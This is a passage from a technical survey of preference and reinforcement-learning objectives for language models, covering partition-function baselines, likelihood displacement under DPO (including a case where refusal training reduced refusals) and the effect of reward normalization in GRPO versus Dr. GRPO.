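| Partly correct (0.7) | −0.23 | +0.2 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Wrong (0) | −0.93 | −0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.007 |

With the exact normalizer, each appearance of the partly correct answer initially lowers its probability, which ends at a tenth of its starting value. If the mean reward is used instead, each appearance initially raises the probability, which ends almost where it started.

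As in other off-policy training, the two baselines give the same average first step and diverge only as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. Correct answers gain equally because their total probability is already one half and can at most double. The mean-reward target would multiply the probability of each correct answer by e^5, or about 148, which is impossible, so training ends at a compromise.

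### The mean reward as a substitute

Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 with the mean reward in place of β log Z. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the objective that this substitution optimizes. They study policy mirror descent, which repeats the KL-regularized step in rounds. In each round, the previous round's policy generates the answers and serves as the reference model.

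They proved that with the mean reward, each round still solves a well-defined problem, but with an extra penalty proportional to the χ² divergence. This divergence is the average of (π/π_old − 1)² over the old policy's answers, so it grows quickly when the new policy makes any answer many times more likely. In the worked case, the penalty's coefficient is about 0.11, similar to the KL penalty's 0.1.

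The effect is strongest on hard prompts. If only 10 percent of answers are correct and the temperature is again 0.1, the target solve rate after one round is 99.96 percent with the exact normalizer and about 75 percent with the mean reward.

This caution is useful because groups are small. If the solve rate is 2 percent and the group has 16 answers, the group contains no correct answer 72 percent of the time, and the estimate of β log Z is then 0. A single correct answer raises that estimate to 0.72 but raises the estimated mean from 0 to only 0.06.

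Xu and colleagues trained two models on automatically checked mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and 2025. For the mean-reward method, it shows results at the best temperature tested.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5 | not tested |
| Mean reward in place of β log Z | 19.6 | 44.0 |

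The mean-reward method used each batch for 16 updates, which made training 4.6 times as fast per token as the on-policy run. Its lead over GRPO could have several causes, because the two losses differ in more than the baseline. Comparing it with the same method using Z estimated from the group tests the baseline directly. The version with the estimated Z was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much higher temperature. At these group sizes, a stable approximation worked better than a noisy estimate of the correct value.

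### Exact values from reward quantiles

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating Z by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces an answer's reward by its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalizer is then the same for every prompt:

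Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1 this gives a baseline of 0.77, so at first training raises the probability of only the top 23 percent of answers. The target probability is about 7 percent of the original for a median answer and ten times the original for the very best answers. Pass-or-fail rewards produce ties, so they need a different formula.

The method estimates the quantile instead of Z, which is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on rare, very high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable direct estimate of Z would take about 10^40 answers. They used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt to estimate the quantiles. However, the quantile discards the size of reward differences, so a prompt whose answers are all nearly equal gets the same spread from 0 to 1 as one with excellent and terrible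 answers.

The next table compares QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO is a DPO variant that normalizes for answer length. REBEL fits differences between rewards, so Z cancels. The chat rows show the length-corrected win percentage on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. The coding row shows the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode problems.

| Task, model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
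|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Chat, Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Coding, Llama 8B | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO led clearly on Llama with UltraFeedback but not on Mistral, where DPO was slightly ahead without the length correction. In the chat experiments, all four methods were trained with signal from the same reward model, and Matrenok and colleagues tuned each over the same number of settings.

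### Learning Z, or freezing it in advance

FlowRL trains a small network to predict log Z from the prompt, using the same squared loss and the same answers as the policy. For a fixed policy, the constant that minimizes squared error is the mean, so the best prediction of β log Z is the average penalized reward of the training answers, which is the baseline in Contrastive Policy Gradient. In the worked case, with answers from the reference model, this prediction would start at the mean reward of 0.5 and reach the exact value of 0.93 only when the policy reached its optimum.

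Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Beyond Normalization* for a version of FlowRL that replaces the reference model with the policy that wrote the latest answers. They proved that the ideal learned value of β log Z equals the solve rate plus β times the KL divergence between the old and the new policy. In their runs the second term stayed below 0.004, so the learned value nearly equaled the mean reward. They used it to pick prompts that the model solves about half the time.

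Their tests cast doubt on the value of learning Z. On five mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL averaged 27.1 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 36.5 percent with the 7B version, while GRPO averaged 29.1 and 37.2 percent. When they computed Z from each group of answers instead of learning it, FlowRL improved faster and ended higher. Their full method did better still, at 32.1 and 40.1 percent, but it also selects prompts and reuses old correct answers.

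Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *DISA* that when Z is trained jointly with the policy, its errors feed directly into the policy's updates, where developers can't measure them separately. The true Z depends only on the reference model, the rewards and the temperature, so DISA estimates it before training the policy. A much larger model writes eight answers per prompt, because the reference model would rarely solve hard prompts. Importance ratios correct for sampling from a different model. A small network then learns to predict the estimates and stays frozen while the policy trains.

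The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

DISA's lead over FlowRL is too small to mean much, especially since Wang and colleagues report an average of 61.3 for DISA on the second model in another comparison. The two methods differ more in the variety of their solutions. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solution strategies on 60 AIME problems on a scale of 1 to 5, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.90 before training, 3.72 after DISA, 3.40 after FlowRL and about 3.0 after GRPO or GSPO. FlowRL beats GRPO here but loses to it in Kim and colleagues' tests, which used different models, data and answer lengths.

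A frozen estimate depends on the quality of the answers used to compute it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 235-billion-parameter model that wrote those answers with a 4-billion-parameter one, DISA's average on Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 65.5 to 37.1 percent, well below GRPO. The small network fitted both sets of estimates about equally well, so its fitting error did not reveal the problem. An error in Z that depends only on the prompt does not bias on-policy updates, so the drop probably came from noisier steps and from updates on slightly stale answers.

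## Why can training make the preferred answer less likely?

Direct preference objectives reward a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and this gap can widen while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The preference loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

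In this section, the experiments on answer pairs use human or AI preferences, except for a set of refusal experiments in which a judge model labeled the answers. The experiments on groups of answers use tasks with automatic checks.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose each answer has its own logit and training pushes one answer down with a step of size 1. That answer's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and each of the other logits rises by its own answer's probability. The table shows the result when the third of three answers is pushed down.

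| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.90 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |

The second answer lost half its probability even though the update did not target it and slightly raised its logit, because the first answer's logit rose ten times as much. For a small step, an answer other than the target gains probability only if its current probability exceeds the sum of all squared probabilities minus the target's probability. That threshold is 0.81 here, and only the first answer is above it. With flatter probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is about 0.10, and the same push against the third answer raises the first two to 0.49 and 0.41.

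Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that the target always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains. The remaining outputs lose the most when the distribution is sharply peaked, as it usually is after pretraining, and when the target is already unlikely. Targets in stored preference pairs are often unlikely because people or other models wrote the answers.

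To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and several kinds of unrelated text. During DPO, every answer they tracked became less likely, and the probability moved to the model's most likely continuations. To measure this shift, they summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen during supervised training. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing certainty could explain why some tuned models repeat phrases.

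### Why doesn't the upward push compensate?

DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, with the same weight as it pushes the rejected answer down. If each answer had its own logit, this would be enough to make the preferred answer more likely. Suppose the second answer in the table is preferred to the third. The side effects of the two pushes on the logits cancel, so a unit step adds 1 to the preferred answer's logit, subtracts 1 from the rejected answer's and leaves the first answer's unchanged. The preferred answer's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Squeezing a single set of separate logits therefore cannot explain displacement, which also requires the answers to share parameters.

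Let s_w and s_l again be the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. After a small DPO step on this pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l,

rejected: s_w · s_l − ‖s_l‖².

The preferred answer becomes less likely when s_w · s_l is larger than ‖s_w‖². This happens when the two scores point in similar directions and the rejected answer's score is longer. For example, if ‖s_w‖² is 4, ‖s_l‖² is 9 and s_w · s_l is 5, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 4. The gap between them grows by 3, so the loss still falls.

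Reward centering does not prevent training from making the preferred answer less likely. The weights on the two answers already sum to zero, but the effect on the preferred answer also depends on the directions and lengths of the scores.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Displacement can occur even when each answer is a single token. A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. One list, the hidden embedding, represents the text so far. The other, the token's unembedding, is the same in every context. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

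In a toy model where each embedding and unembedding is a single number, let the unembeddings be −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". A unit step of training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the unembeddings stay fixed, this changes the logits by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never".

| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
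| Start | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| After four steps | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

The model now favors "No" over "Never" by 46 to 1, up from 17 to 1, and it usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues analyzed the general case by treating hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change freely. They proved that the preferred token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

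W₊ · W₋ + Σ π(z) W_z · (W₊ − W₋),

where W₊ and W₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens and the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when likely alternatives point in the direction of the difference W₊ − W₋. The alternatives most aligned with that direction also gain the most. Because similar tokens largely cancel in the difference, what remains may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token.

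The experiment used statements that a model must agree or disagree with in one token. The model first had one pass of supervised training on the preferred tokens, and each DPO run then trained it on a single prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
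|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

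When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the shift in probability was harmless, because a lowercase "yes" is as good as "Yes". When they had similar meanings, answers with the opposite meaning also became more likely. Earlier explanations for the preferred answer's decline were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the preceding supervised stage. Here, the decline occurred with just one training prompt and single-token answers, and the results were similar without the supervised stage and with IPO instead of DPO.

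### Which pairs cause displacement?

For longer answers, hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues turned their theory into a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden embeddings at all token positions of the preferred answer to get H₊, and do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

CHES has the same form as the condition on the scores, s_w · s_l − ‖s_w‖², but computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data. If H₊ is (2, 1), a rejected answer with H₋ = (3, 1) has a CHES of 7 − 5 = 2, and one with H₋ = (0, 2) has a CHES of 2 − 5 = −3, so the theory predicts more displacement for the first pair. CHES replaces the theory's token-by-token coefficients with 1. The team justified this simplification by finding that most of these coefficients were positive in practice.

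They ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO separately on each. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly. Training on high-CHES sets sharply lowered the preferred answers' log-probability, while training on low-CHES sets raised it. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the outcome.

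CHES also depends on answer length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected answer raises the score by adding more positive terms. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version to select training data.

### How refusal training reduced refusals

In the clearest case of harm, DPO training meant to make two models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers per prompt from the model being trained. A judge model identified refusals, which counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 percent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 percent, down from 80.5 percent. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar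 amounts.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over a similar one resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability shifted to answers that complied. The refusal rate fell when the team trained only on these pairs, and also when it trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

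The answers came from the models being trained, so training on a model's own answers does not prevent displacement. However, the answers in each pair were unusually similar. Training on human-labeled answers from a variety of models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement in ordinary chat data is frequently benign. Displacement may do more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to reduce performance on math and reasoning, and points out that only a few answers to such problems are correct. Most of the answers that could gain the lost probability are therefore wrong.

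### Is displacement still a problem?

These experiments date from 2024, and in later work the effect varies widely between models. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), Mouiche and Bahi ran DPO on pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences. The average log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. It fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size. On the UltraFeedback dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more likely.

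*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced much of the decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few outlier tokens whose probability dropped sharply. If one token becomes a thousand times less likely and nothing else changes, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely. A large average drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the preferred style or content throughout.

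Some reports use "displacement" more loosely than Razin and colleagues do. *ACPO* (2026) describes it in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the implied reward of preferred answers rose, then declined to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. Because the implied reward of the preferred answers was still positive, they remained more likely than under the reference model. By Razin and colleagues' definition, this is a late decline from a peak, not displacement over the whole run.

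These language models all have at most 8 billion parameters, so the measurements don't show how strong the effect is in the largest current systems.

### Changing the data or the weights

**Filtering similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The method therefore required discarding at least 85 percent of the data, but this dataset was unusually repetitive, and an ordinary one might lose a different share.

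A common alternative is to add a supervised term for the preferred answer to the loss. If DPO gives the preferred and rejected answers weights of w and −w, the weights become w + λ and −w, where λ is the strength of the added term. In the refusal experiment, this also prevented the drop without discarding data, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push on the rejected answer by multiplying its implied reward by a factor f between 0 and 1, so the weights become w and −fw. In the numerical example above, f = 0.7 changes the preferred answer by 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 instead of −1, and the rejected one by 5 − 6.3 = −1.3 instead of −4. The preferred answer now gains, but the gap grows by only 1.8 instead of 3.

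This is equivalent to lowering a baseline. With w = 1 and f = 0.8, the weights are +1 and −0.8, the same as rewards of +0.9 and −0.9 produce with a baseline of −0.1. The mean reward is 0, so the baseline is slightly below it. Arnal and colleagues used a similar offset to avoid collapse on answers from an older policy. A baseline below the mean reward can prevent displacement that exact centering does not.

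The benefit depends on the scores of the two answers pointing in broadly the same direction. Yang and colleagues proved that the preferred answer's log-probability after one DPO-Shift step differs from its value after one DPO step by an amount proportional to (1 − f) s_w · s_l. With a Llama 3-8B model, s_w · s_l was positive for 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. For the others, weakening the downward push on the rejected answer makes the preferred answer less likely than DPO would. The DPO-Shift step also narrowed the gap between the two answers, relative to DPO, for 81.7 percent of pairs, so the team recommends values of f close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and in direct comparisons of answers.

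**Gating the rejected answer's gradient.** Mouiche and Bahi make the factor depend on how unlikely the rejected answer has become. One version computes the geometric mean of its token probabilities, m, and multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by

g = σ(50(m − 0.10)).

At m = 0.20 the factor is 0.99, so training is almost ordinary DPO, but at m = 0.05 the factor is only 0.08. This targets the case where squeezing is worst, when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. It also makes the gap in the loss smaller, so the pair takes longer to count as learned and the upward push on the preferred answer lasts longer. A second version uses a low percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean.

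The next table compares methods by how much log-probabilities change from the start of preference training on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. Ren and Sutherland proposed the remedy "Supervised training on both answers first", which makes the rejected answer more likely before DPO pushes it down. Cal-DPO is a DPO variant that ties each answer's implied reward to a fixed target.

| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
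|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Supervised training on both answers first | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gating by mean probability | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gating by low percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The methods with the widest gaps did the most damage elsewhere, so the gap alone is a poor measure of progress. Gating did best on preferred answers, but only slightly better than the older Cal-DPO. Gating's advantage is that developers can add it to other objectives. It also raised the preferred answers' probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, including those where DPO caused little displacement.

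Supervised training on both answers did not raise the preferred answers' probability in this comparison. Ren and Sutherland had instead evaluated it by the quality of generated text, which is a different measure. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the standard pipeline 69 percent of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60 percent of the time. Evidence on how gating affects quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred gated models in 52 to 69 percent of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi list human judgments and standard benchmarks as future work.

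In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine three loss terms and use no reference model. The first is supervised training on the preferred answer. The second penalizes very low token probabilities in the rejected answer. Before weighting, this penalty is about 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 0.4 at 0.29 and 21 at 0.01. It therefore strongly discourages training from pushing a token's probability close to zero, and such outliers can account for most of a fall in an answer's likelihood. The third term widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities until it reaches 1.5. Afanasyev and Iov report higher scores than DPO and SimPO with Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They ran each method with one fixed group of settings and one random seed, so small differences are hard to interpret.

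### Changing where the gradient is measured

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) leave the weights on the two answers unchanged. Their method first moves the model's parameters slightly, computes the gradient at the new point and applies it to the original parameters. This makes the update sensitive to curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes along a given direction.

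Luo and colleagues analyze the difference between the model's probabilities and a training label. A downward push makes this difference grow. In a direction with curvature λ, it grows by a factor of about 1 + kλ per step, where k depends on the step size. Growth is fastest where the curvature is high, and they identify this as the source of squeezing. A suitable perturbation changes the factor to 1 + k(λ − cλ²). If k = 0.1 and c = 0.5, growth slows from 5 to 3.75 percent per step in a direction with curvature 0.5, but only from 0.5 to 0.49 percent in a direction with curvature 0.05. A perturbation with the wrong sign makes squeezing worse.

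The full method nearly doubles the computation needed for training, so Luo and colleagues perturb only the model's output layer, which adds almost none. They used sharpness-aware updates to train GPT-2 on web-based question answering and Pythia-2.8B on summaries, and tracked the probabilities of different answers. The preferred answers became more likely, the rejected ones lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident answers stopped gaining probability. They also report better benchmark results than DPO for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. Their theory, like Ren and Sutherland's, describes a classifier with fixed features.

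Another approach changes the divergence that ties the model to the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL divergence that keep the method tractable but remove DPO's tendency to drive both answers' probabilities toward zero.

### Do single steps explain whole runs?

Most of these explanations describe a single update. In the comparison by Mouiche and Bahi, DPO-Shift ended with a slightly wider gap than DPO, although the one-step theorem for DPO-Shift predicts a narrower gap for most pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue more generally, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, that the effect of a single downward push may not last, because the model changes and upward pushes interact with the downward one.

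They had the fully trained model answer held-out prompts and treated its answers as the endpoint of training. At earlier checkpoints, they measured whether the upward and downward parts of the update each moved the model toward or away from that endpoint. When training consisted only of downward pushes, as in methods for making a model forget data, those pushes moved the model steadily toward the endpoint. This agrees with the one-step account, in which a downward push determines where the probability goes.

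With DPO, by contrast, the upward part accounted for most of the effect on new prompts from the training dataset, and the downward part had no clear effect. On prompts from another dataset, the upward part moved the model toward the endpoint early in training while the downward part moved it away, and later the two switched roles. Removing either part while it pointed away from the endpoint lowered the model's win rate, so the opposing push was still useful. In PPO and GRPO, the downward part opposed the upward part throughout, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way of preserving alternatives.

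The endpoint is whatever the final model writes, good or bad, and the measurements do not track the preferred answers' probability, so they are not evidence against displacement. They do cast doubt on the idea that developers should always weaken the downward push as training proceeds. Gating weakens it once rejected answers become unlikely, which tends to happen late. Wang and colleagues' version of DPO instead starts with only the upward push and gradually shifts toward the downward one. It beat standard DPO in win rate over three random seeds per model. Both teams report improvements from these opposite schedules, possibly because the gating team mainly measured the probability of stored answers and Wang and colleagues the quality of new ones.

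### The same effect in group-based training

Group methods also push some answers down, and their advantages sum to zero for each prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists GRPO, DPO and methods for making models forget as cases where downward pushes can cause squeezing.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for this drop in likelihood in mathematics training, where answers were checked automatically. For each question, they sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update from the original model and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They use the term lazy likelihood displacement for cases where this log-probability falls or barely rises. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers became less likely on a substantial share of questions. Two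 Qwen models more often showed very small gains.

Without the downward pushes, the probability of sampled correct answers rose much more on many questions but less on some. Raising this probability as much as possible does not necessarily solve more problems. A full training run without downward pushes scored 39.8 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent for GRPO.

The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were almost right, such as one that contained the correct result in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative advantage, even tokens in correct steps, many of which also appear in the correct answers. Deng and colleagues extended the theory behind CHES to groups and used it to find the tokens whose suppression most harms the correct answers. Their method weakens or removes the negative advantage on those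 tokens only. In the single-update test, it increased the correct answers' gains on every question, while exempting the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with selected tokens spared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8 | 39.6 |
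| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The table shows average accuracy in percent on the five benchmarks. The gains are consistent but small, and some are based on very few problems. For the 3B model, a 12.5-point gain on the AMC competition problems accounts for all of the improvement in the average.

Displacement can be far more destructive when a model uses tools over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. At first, rewards rose while the likelihood of correct answers stagnated. Between about steps 60 and 120, that likelihood fell slowly while rewards kept rising. Then it fell sharply, the gradient rose sharply and training collapsed. In a single-update test on the smaller model during this last phase, correct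 answers became less likely on more than half of the questions.

Steps shared by correct and wrong answers appear to matter here too. By step 140, about 60 percent of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO still lowered the probability of those searches because the final answers were wrong. Search results also contribute, because the model did not generate them and assigns lower probability to the text it generates after them. As correct answers lose probability, the model becomes less confident, which strengthens the influence of unlikely wrong answers and makes correct answers even less likely.

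Deng and colleagues add a penalty that applies only when a search or answer becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over GRPO on seven question-answering benchmarks, by 45 percent for the 3B model and 37 percent for the 7B model. Much of that gain may come from keeping training stable for longer, since GRPO is prone to collapse in this setting. This supports displacement as a cause of the collapse, but it doesn't rule out the mismatch between generation and training software that other researchers blame, because penalizing falling likelihood could also limit the damage from that mismatch.

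## What changes when rewards are divided by their spread?

After subtracting the group mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike the subtraction, this division changes the average update, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

Write r̄ for the mean reward of a group and σ for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from r̄. The advantage of answer i is

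GRPO: (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

Dr. GRPO: rᵢ − r̄.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Most of the experiments below use automatic checks or recorded outcomes, and the rest involve learned reward models and opinion surveys.

### Groups of eight answers

All answers to a prompt share the same σ, so dividing by it rescales their advantages relative to those on other prompts but not relative to each other. The table shows groups of eight answers, each with a reward of 1 or 0.

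| Correct answers | σ | GRPO: success, failure | Dr. GRPO: success, failure | Update size, GRPO | Update size, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When seven of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.875 and σ is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33. Each success is 0.125 above the mean and the one failure is 0.875 below it, which gives +0.38 and −2.65 after dividing by σ. When all rewards are equal, σ is zero, so software adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

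The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the difference between the average scores of the successes and the failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this factor is σ for GRPO and σ² for Dr. GRPO. An even split between successes and failures therefore produces the largest update under both methods, while a 7 to 1 split gets 66 percent of that update under GRPO and 44 percent under Dr. GRPO.

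Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a whole batch gives every prompt in it the same divisor. This acts like a change of step size and does not shift weight between prompts within the batch.

### What does each method maximize?

For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the objective follows in three steps.

1. In a large group, the mean reward is close to the solve rate p, and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)).
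2. Without the division, the average update is E[(r − p)s], which equals ∇p, the gradient of the solve rate. Dr. GRPO therefore climbs p, averaged over prompts.
3. With the division, the average update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The gradient of any function F(p) is its slope F′(p) times ∇p, so GRPO climbs the function whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That function is 2 arcsin √p.

The last step follows from the chain rule. The slope of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²) and the slope of √p is 1/(2√p), so the slope of 2 arcsin √p is 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

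Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that statisticians know this function as a variance-stabilizing transformation. An estimate of p from n attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which depends on p, but twice the arcsine of the estimate's square root has a variance of about 1/n for almost any p. This makes the function convenient for comparing proportions, but it is not a reason to train a model to maximize it.

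The slope of GRPO's objective is 2 at a solve rate of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99, so GRPO gives more weight to progress on very hard and very easy prompts. Raising a solve rate from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.10. Under Dr. GRPO, each improvement adds 0.05. In Decugis and colleagues' notation, dividing by the spread is one choice of c, the factor that weights prompts.

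In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) observe that 2 arcsin √p rises whenever p rises, so both methods have the same optimum for a single prompt. They also have the same optimum for many prompts if the model is flexible enough to solve them all. The objectives can lead to different models when prompts compete for the same parameters or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation of p over p itself, and they expect the best choice to vary by task.

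### Small groups weaken the emphasis

The arcsine objective describes GRPO with large groups. If a prompt has a solve rate of 0.05, all answers in a group of eight are wrong 66 percent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the prompt. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO increases the weight of this prompt relative to one with a solve rate of 0.5. The increase is a factor of 2.3 in the large-group limit, but only 1.3 with groups of eight.

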